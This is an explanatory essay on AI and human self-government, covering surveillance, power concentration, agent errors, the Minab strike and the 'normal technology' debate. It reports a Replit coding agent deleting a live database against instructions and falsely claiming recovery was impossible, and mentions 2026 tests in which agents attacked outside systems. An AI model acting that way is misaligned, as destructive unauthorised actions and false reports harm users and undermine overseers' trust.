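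AI companies have a growing motive to manipulate their users. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the unpaid version of ChatGPT, and Swissinfo reports that it has since begun in the United States and some other countries. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay by a security expert and a data scientist on Schneier on Security, sees such moves as signs of a future in which AI companies profit from this manipulation. However, advertisements have long paid for newspapers and search engines, and the people who use them can still vote against the owners' wishes.

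Other companies sell political influence. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different readers. Almost nobody read the articles. Most of the other influence campaigns that Anthropic found also reached few people, and those that reached a real audience generally did so through state radio or television, which already had one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise observes that people who misuse its models typically still rely on ordinary websites and social media accounts.

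AI has evidently made propaganda cheap to produce, but it has not made people listen to it. The companies that run popular chatbots differ from the French agency because users come to them and often trust them. Hendrycks and his co-authors feared that a few companies might in this way come to control which accounts of events people believe, and warned that AI could give companies enough control over politics to drown out citizens' voices. An election in which the main chatbots all quietly favoured the same candidate would be a serious loss of collective autonomy, but none of the cases here comes close to that.

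### States that watch everyone

In October 2025, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reported that the company had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked its chatbot for help with monitoring people and profiling critics. According to IT Brew (2025), the users had sought designs and promotional material for monitoring tools but had not carried out the monitoring.

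In a case from Mali that went much further, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, infer that people have met in secret, and write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the consultant designed the platform to bypass that requirement. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not stop the platform because it uses AI models that run on its operators' own machines.

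The same report describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. It once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit already shows, on a small scale, the mechanism that worries Davidson and his co-authors, because an analyst with doubts can leak a file or deliberately lose it, and most of the unit's analysts are gone.

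These cases fall well short of lasting domination. The governments were mostly pursuing the same dissidents and minorities as before, and none gained new power. Police officers still have to arrest the protest organisers that software can identify. The Malian platform is the most alarming case because it covers nearly everyone with a phone and took so few people to build. It is harder to say whether governments as a whole moved from planning to practice between 2025 and 2026, since each company reports only on its own users.

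Governments could also use AI for censorship. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a government offering its citizens a fact-checking AI that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers about human rights abuses. Its accuracy on other subjects would make those false answers more persuasive.

### Would rivals and defenders stop them?

Power is still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, electoral democracies are home to more than two billion people, even the largest national economy makes up at most a quarter of world GDP, and every company's share is below 1%. The leading AI developers also keep each other in check to some extent. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other.

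However, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a lead of a few months could come to matter more if growth keeps accelerating, because a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same path. If country B always reaches country A's level one year later, the ratio of A's economy to B's equals the factor by which A grew over the past year. If both double every year, A stays twice as large. If growth speeds up until economies expand tenfold in a year, A becomes ten times as large as B, although B is still only one year behind.

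B might steal A's technology or persuade other countries to ally with it, and factories take time to build however clever their designers are. The arithmetic shows how a balance of power could fail, but it depends on a burst of growth that may not happen.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 of those 23 percentage points, mainly because the company's own government would see it growing too powerful and could stop it. The two likeliest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. A government allied with a company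 in this way has a reason not to restrain it. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model built on more gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes deserves more attention than the total.

Defenders will have AI as well. Cotra compares this to the police, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software companies already use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and similar defences may work against fraud and foreign armies. But this leaves everyone dependent on the AI that defends them, which Cotra considers extremely precarious. Defensive AI is also little help against a coup by the person who commands it, such as a president who controls the system guarding parliament.

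Past dictatorships never achieved total control. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a huge network of informers in a country of some 16 million people, yet the regime collapsed in 1989. AI could remove some of the old limits. It can read every message, which no staff of that size could do, and Hendrycks and his co-authors add that it would not die. Many dictatorships have fallen or softened after the dictator's death, which would be less likely if AI systems kept enforcing his wishes. These systems might also preserve his values. If people had trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s, those systems might still be enforcing the prejudices of the time.

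A dictator who relied on AI would still have other weaknesses. Dictators make bad decisions partly because frightened officials tell them what they want to hear, and an AI system that flatters its user would be no improvement. Someone would also have to inherit the right to give the machines orders, and a dispute over succession could split the regime.

One objection is that people might see a seizure of power coming and unite against it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that her big worry is that they might not understand what was happening, either because events moved too fast or because powerful people were deliberately spreading confusion. The objection is still strong where courts and newspapers work, as they did in Seoul. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that concentrated power is not in itself permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the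 available means of correction would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain well how a small group could take power, but it is less clear why the group, or its heirs, could never lose it.

### Whose orders AI should follow

Preventing a takeover by AI would not prevent people from using AI to dominate others. The classic argument about AI takeover concerns a system that ignores its controllers' intentions, whereas a dictator would want one that carries them out faithfully. Making AI obedient could even increase the danger, since a sensible general would hand an army over to machines only if confident they would not rebel. The two dangers can also occur together. Someone could use AI to seize power, dismiss the people who might have objected, and then have nobody left to help if the AI turns out to have goals of its own.

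One answer is to build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier would. Such systems can still be kept under human control, because a system can decline to fire on a crowd and still let people switch it off. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse and to check their systems for secret loyalties.

The record of refusals so far is mixed. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the propagandist in the Central African Republic, who wanted to provoke the security forces into acting against them. It also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but did less well when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. A user linked to the Chinese security services was refused, rephrased the request, and got a document that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".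 Anthropic says it is using such failures to improve its safeguards. A government that runs a model on its own computers can also retrain it until it stops refusing.

Stricter control over who may use AI would make that harder, but it has its own dangers. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that governments trying to prevent a terrorist attack might watch everyone closely and reserve powerful AI for a trusted minority. They call this an overcorrection that could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. Attempts to prevent an AI takeover carry a similar risk. A state that used its lead in AI to shut down every other project might end a reckless race, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* predicts that it would also make its own dominance permanent.

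Wide access may be no safer, since it also gives capable models to secret police and would-be mass murderers. Hendrycks and his co-authors would like the most dangerous systems either not to exist or to belong to a democratically accountable body, with no more monitoring than safety requires. But such a body may be hard to keep accountable if its AI is far better than anyone else's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest sharing the most capable systems among several parties and buying the AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. A legislature with its own access could then use AI to examine the president's use of it.

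## The view that errors in systems people depend on are the nearer danger

According to one view, people should worry first about AI that works badly, or that works as designed in a situation its designers didn't foresee. Such AI could cause serious harm even if neither the system nor any person were hostile. Eric Hal Schwartz makes a popular version of this argument in TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil*. He argues that the more an agent such as a Dot can do alone, the more it matters when it misunderstands an instruction.

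Errors are the nearer danger in the sense that they require no new abilities, only a fallible system and people who rely on it. A takeover would require AI that can defeat governments. Bengio and colleagues list legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents, and a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In February 2026, they found that AI systems had generally become more reliable, but that no combination of methods made them reliable enough for critical uses.

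### How an error grows

An agent's later steps build on its earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. Its chance of success over *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100. If nine in ten errors are caught and repaired, the chance over 100 steps rises to about 90%. Long tasks are therefore feasible for an imperfect agent if it can find most of its own mistakes.

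Errors are unusually easy to detect in programming, because a failed test shows that something is wrong. Other work often gives no such signal. An agent that misreads an invoice may pay the wrong sum, update the accounts to match, and use those accounts to order next month's stock. The figures will all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't necessarily prevent errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a system for reviewing research in which a lead agent divides a question into parts and gives each part to another agent. If the lead agent misstates the question, the others may do thorough work on the wrong one.

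Errors can also affect many users at once. For example, 100 hospitals might each schedule operations with an AI system that fails one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one hospital's system is down on an average day, and its neighbours can take the urgent cases. If all 100 run the same model and it fails everywhere at once, then on one day in a hundred no neighbour can help. Each hospital has the same failure rate in both cases, so it would see no reason in its own records to choose a different supplier. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence of such shared failures among agents in actual use.

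Speed adds to the damage. An agent that needs nobody to approve its letters can send 5,000 of them before the first recipient complains.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as an alternative to the traditional practice of explaining an accident by finding the part that failed. In STAMP, a system is safe while it stays within certain limits, and accidents happen when control over its interacting parts is too weak to keep it there. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to AI.

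STAMP uses much the same loop of sensing, deciding and intervening as Chin and colleagues. It also includes a "process model", the controller's picture of what it controls, whether the controller is a person or a program. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can cause harm even when every component behaves exactly as intended.

For example, a hospital's agent might order a drug whenever the stock falls below a week's supply, while the supplier's agent holds back small orders until it can fill a lorry. Both follow their instructions, and the ward runs out of the drug. Making either agent more accurate would not help, because neither has made a mistake, so someone would have to change the arrangement between them.

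A related method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), looks for such problems in advance. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how they might happen. These can include failing to act and taking the right action too late.

Almost any accident can be fitted to this scheme afterwards, so its value depends on whether it helps engineers find hazards beforehand that they would otherwise miss. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They cover only a simple control loop and leave systems of many agents for later work, although interactions would probably cause the most trouble in those systems.

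### Coding agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, wrote that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, so the deletion comes close to self-directed action. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

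Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating customers' experimental databases from their live ones. This was a sensible fix whatever had gone wrong inside the model, because an agent doing experimental work didn't need permission to delete live records. If Lemkin had believed the false statement about recovery, it could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

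A product manager named Anuraag Gupta described a smaller loss the same month. He had asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move his files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it gives the file the folder's name instead, so each file overwrote the one before. Checking that the folder existed before moving the files would have prevented the loss.

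Amazon disputed AI's role in the outage involving its agent Kiro. It blamed overly broad access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Even if that is right, the agent may still have contributed, because permissions that are harmless with a cautious engineer may be dangerous with an agent that works quickly.

Cases like these became public because somebody chose to describe them or a journalist found out, so they can't show how often agents delete data. Lemkin could recover his because he had a backup and noticed the loss at once.

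### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it at 175 or more. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. The account below therefore relies largely on unnamed officials.

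The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to attack each target and suggested which munitions to use.

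*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the base. Some analysts noticed, but the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst wrote a warning in 2019 that nobody ever saw. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed compressed timetables and heavy reliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had reduced its staff for preventing civilian harm.

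Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Its position has some support. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials who blamed the people who had built the target list over decades. Albergotti thought AI would probably not have made the error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. The law professor Rebecca Crootof made a similar argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She recalls a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

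Both wrote in the spring, before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays that report and says that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. The two statements are compatible, since the person who approves a machine's recommendation can also be the last person able to stop it.

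Air Force Times gives figures from a 2024 report in which Maven identified objects in images correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In Minab, however, the military had the right building but the wrong description of it, so better image recognition would have helped only if somebody had used it to question the database.

In Leveson's terms, the sensors worked, since satellites photographed the playground and an analyst noticed it, but the process model was wrong because the warning never reached the database. The software may have worked as its designers intended and still have led to a faster strike based on an old mistake. Reviewers kept the authority to say no but lacked the information and time to use it well. That is a loss of autonomy as well as a failure of accuracy, though a slight one compared with what the children and their families lost.

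Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether slower planning would have saved the school, though the earlier strikes suggest that it might not have. AI more clearly increased the number of targets. If one target in a thousand is wrongly labelled, an army that strikes 1,300 places in a month will make one or two such mistakes, and one that strikes 13,000, as American and Israeli forces did in the first month, will make about thirteen. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Faster analysis could have given them more time, but commanders used it to hit more targets.

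### How an error could become a catastrophe

Killing 156 people is an atrocity or a terrible accident, depending on what the commanders knew, but a global catastrophe would involve millions of deaths, several orders of magnitude more. An error would have to spread or set off something larger to kill that many people.

Shared infrastructure is one way an error could spread. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. No AI agent was involved, and most of the computers were working again within days.

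An error in agents that manage electricity could be worse, because so much else needs power. Phones and water pumps stop when their batteries and fuel run out, and engineers need phones to coordinate a restart. A blackout of several weeks across a continent could kill many people. It seems less likely to end human self-government permanently, because people elsewhere could send generators and engineers. A permanent loss would require the same fault to hit nearly every region and the repair to depend on the systems that had failed.

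Military escalation could do more damage in less time. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He was right; the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. If software had passed the warning on as a confirmed attack, with a recommended response and two minutes to approve it, his doubts might have come too late.

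Two armies with fast automated systems could also respond to each other's mistakes. Stock markets had a mild version of this problem on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down sharply before they largely recovered within the hour. A five-second automatic halt in one futures market helped to stop the fall. Exchanges can make every trader pause, but nobody can force two hostile armies to do so, and their governments would have to agree on a pause before a crisis.

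An institution might also become unable to work without a system it no longer trusts. Hours before the strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Olson (2026) reports in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that American forces used it in the strikes anyway, and that removing it from the Pentagon's systems would take months. In this case, the Pentagon needed only time to switch to a rival's product. If every available product were faulty, it would have to go back to methods that its staff might no longer know.

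### Are errors noticed and corrected?

One reply is that people find errors and fix them. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices. Replit changed its product within days of one customer's complaint. People fixing an error also don't have to deal with a system that hides the problem or resists repair, as a misaligned one might.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has tightened its targeting procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. A program that compared every target with recent images and public business listings might well have found the school. But if the program had checked targets only against the old database, it would have confirmed the mistake, and this second approval could have made the reviewers more confident.

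People also need to know what happened before they can correct errors. A military spokesperson claimed to have "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI, according to Airwars' investigation *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026). Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare them with strikes that didn't. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. The Associated Press found that there was still no final public account of the attack more than 120 days later, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

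Some harm also happens before anyone can learn from the failure, and deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup. Aviation could learn from crashes because each one left the rest of the world's airports working. The reply is therefore strong for frequent, visible failures that leave people with another way to do the job, but much weaker for a fault that stays hidden until it affects everyone, or an error that starts a war before anyone can investigate it.

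Making a system more reliable can leave people less able to cope when it fails. If a hospital's scheduling software fails every month, the staff remember how to manage with a whiteboard, but if it fails once in twenty years, probably nobody who used the whiteboard will still work there.

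## The view that catastrophe is unlikely or that delegation preserves autonomy

Many people take AI seriously but do not expect it to end human self-government, and their reasons differ too much to call them all sceptics. Some think AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt and keep control. Others think people gain autonomy when AI does their chores or gives them expert help they could not afford before. A few philosophers doubt that human control over AI is always good, and one has argued that humanity should make way for artificial successors. Any of these positions could be right even if the others are wrong.

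### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI will be adopted slowly. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor.

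They separate the invention of a method from its use. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, follow one example through four stages. Researchers develop language models, companies turn them into code editors, individuals use the editors to make simple apps, and eventually people expect software tailored to each of them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of those limits. For example, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers.

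In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They expect effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which changes how people work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. About 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

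Bengio and colleagues, however, find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026. They add that fewer than 10% of people probably use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The two accounts mostly measure different things. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week is a weekly user, but her employer and local council may work exactly as they did before.

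Slow diffusion is supposed to protect human control because, on this account, AI does good or harm when people deploy it. Courts, insurers, employers and regulators then have many chances to influence what happens, and people's jobs increasingly consist of supervising AI. In a separate argument about safety, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. A system can't issue itself a medical licence, for example, however much it improves its own design. In 2025 they thought this kind of control didn't look particularly hard.

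Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised part of this view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after AI agents attacked outside companies' computers during tests that year, they conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also conceded that they had underrated how unevenly AI improves, and so had underestimated how quickly it could advance in a field like hacking. They still think that known methods would have prevented the best-known attack. They also think the incidents support their expectation of continuity, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

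The first of those concessions weakens the guide's argument for worrying less about the speed of technical progress. The guide's reason was that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. But if an agent can break into a company's computers before anyone has bought it, slow adoption does not prevent that harm.

Slow adoption also does not protect people from criminals who use AI. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but doubts that its risks are normal. Replying to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers. They point out that programs have found software flaws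 at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. But they admit that AI could upset the balance again, at least for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

### The record of forecasts

People have also doubted that AI will be catastrophic because they expected technical progress to be slow, but recent progress has been faster than most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have produced good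 forecasts.

The table gives some of the forecasts that Todd checked, including his own.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
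| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solving a mathematical problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
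| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a famous problem by the end of 2027. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores made AI look further from success than it was.

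Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Both helped write the scenario, so the assessment isn't independent, though its result is unfavorable to them.

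AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August. Four were wrong, and all four expected too much of AI. This seems at first to contradict Todd, but the site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably the least careful, and five cases prove little. Still, three of the wrong predictions were about workplaces: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code in 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was purely about ability. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that pattern, and the last row of the table fits it too.

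Sales figures fit this view less well. *AI 2027* expected the largest AI company to earn $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's annual sales rate at about $65 billion that month, so customers were spending even faster than in a scenario most people thought wild. Companies can buy a tool long before they reorganise around it, but spending this much gives them a strong reason to start reorganising.

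Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because they thought good forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on such questions. A year later, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were close to top human performance, and that programs held five of the top ten places in a leading tournament, including first. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Both may be biased, since de Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters and Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but tournament results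 are hard to distort. The prediction still barely holds, because matching individual experts isn't the same as clearly beating a well-equipped team.

They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, a chatbot talked people into choosing the worse of two virtual funds, which is some evidence against that prediction.

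### Time is useful only to institutions that use it

Slow technical progress has therefore become a poor reason for calm. Slow adoption is a better reason, but it only provides more time. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which means passing laws, funding defences and getting many agencies to work together. They admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well. Their guide cites American air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, to show how slowly institutions adopt what would help them. An institution that slow might also be late to notice that it had lost control of something.

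Slow change is also little comfort against gradual disempowerment, which is expected to be slow anyway. If officials stop checking a system's recommendations over thirty years instead of five, they have longer to object, but each year's change is smaller and easier to overlook. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor offer more of a hope about how jobs will change than an argument that supervision will be real. They also note in their guide that technical progress has been easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, predicted the technology of 2026 with what they call eerie accuracy, but was mostly wrong about society. That is as much a reason to distrust confident stories in which institutions cope as detailed stories of collapse.

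In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but says he isn't very worried, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He is probably right about employment, but whether such a milestone could suddenly threaten human control depends on what a much more capable system could do before customers adopt it. The 2026 attacks give more reason to worry about that. The guide concedes that if its authors are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

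A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Muse and Dots come close to that description and may already be a test of his view. Whether they meet his condition depends on how often they make mistakes when unsupervised and whether people use them for more than shopping.

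The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that this question matters less than whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. The objection has some force where autonomy is concerned. Electricity changed what people could do, but people can also ask AI what they should do, including whom to marry.

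### When handing over a decision preserves autonomy

Delegation looks like a loss of autonomy only if autonomy means doing things oneself. The disabled activists who started the independent living movement in Berkeley, California, around 1970 rejected that definition. For them, a man who needs help getting dressed is independent if he decides when he gets up and who helps him. By the same reasoning, a woman who has an AI agent fill in her insurance claims so she can spend the evening with her children hasn't given up anything she wanted to keep. A tenant who learns from a chatbot that his landlord can't legally evict him has more options than he had before.

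Chin and colleagues describe people's goals as a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher ones, and losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A head teacher who doesn't choose the bus route for a school trip is still in charge of the school. But the levels can affect each other. An assistant that only sorts a person's messages has a minor task, yet over the years it affects which friends she hears from and which causes she knows about, and so what she wants.

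Much of the philosophical argument that delegation can preserve autonomy predates AI agents. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treated autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and to accept or change them. Someone with that capacity can autonomously decide to do what her doctor says. Joseph Raz argued that people have good reason to follow an authority when they would act better by following it than by relying on their own judgement. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

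Drawing on both, handing over a decision is an exercise of autonomy to the extent that:

- The goal is the person's own, and she can change it later.
- She has good grounds to trust the delegate with this particular task, including some idea of whose interests it serves.
- She can find out how things went without doing all the work again.
- She can take the decision back, which requires another way of getting the thing done and somebody who still knows how.
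- The decision isn't one that matters mainly because she makes it, such as whether to forgive her brother.

These conditions come in degrees. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, so for an hour he couldn't take his decision back. But the plan was his own, and the restraint ended when the ship had passed the Sirens. John Stuart Mill thought nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. The two cases differ in scope and duration. A person who lets an agent invest her savings for a year is in roughly Odysseus's position, while someone who irrevocably signs over every financial decision for life is closer to Mill's slave.

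Given these conditions, Krook's tipping point, at which AI decides so much better than people that deciding for oneself stops making sense, looks less inevitable. A machine's better judgement gives a person reason to trust it, which satisfies one condition. But it doesn't make the goal her own or give her a way to change her mind, and it is irrelevant when the decision matters because she makes it herself.

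Groups can delegate on the same terms. In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates. The government still chooses the inflation target, the Bank publishes its reasoning, and the governor has to write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. Parliament could take the power back with a single act, and thousands of economists outside the Bank could advise Parliament on what to do next. Few people think Britain governs itself less because of this arrangement. The benefits office, where only the supplier can alter the agent, meets almost none of these conditions, even though a council handed over the work just as lawfully.

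How engineers build AI affects how easy the conditions are to meet. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose "white-box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, uncertainties and intermediate steps so that people could step in partway. They ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding agents had learned to produce working programs that nobody can read. They think programmers would have found such agents dystopian, because the agents would have replaced them instead of adding to their abilities. Records of how professionals work step by step are scarce in law and medicine, so AI in those fields could easily develop in the same unreadable way. Speed also matters, because someone whose assistant takes twenty minutes to answer each question is at best delegating and isn't really working with it.

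Unger and Narayanan call their view a minority position in their field, whose dominant aim is to automate human work. They expect businesses to adopt it for commercial reasons, and say that some already have after disappointing attempts at full automation. But those commercial reasons may last only as long as people improve the result. If a firm's agents did better alone, it would have to value human involvement for its own sake to keep people involved.

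### When each step is reasonable and the total is not

People who fear gradual disempowerment can accept all of this and still worry. They think people could meet every condition each time they delegated something and still end up with an arrangement nobody would have chosen.

The economist Alfred Kahn described a case of this in 1966. Although the railway serving Ithaca, New York, ran reliably in bad weather, people preferred to drive or fly when the weather was good. Each choice was sensible, but together they left the railway with too few fares, and it stopped carrying passengers without anyone having asked residents whether they wanted to lose the service.

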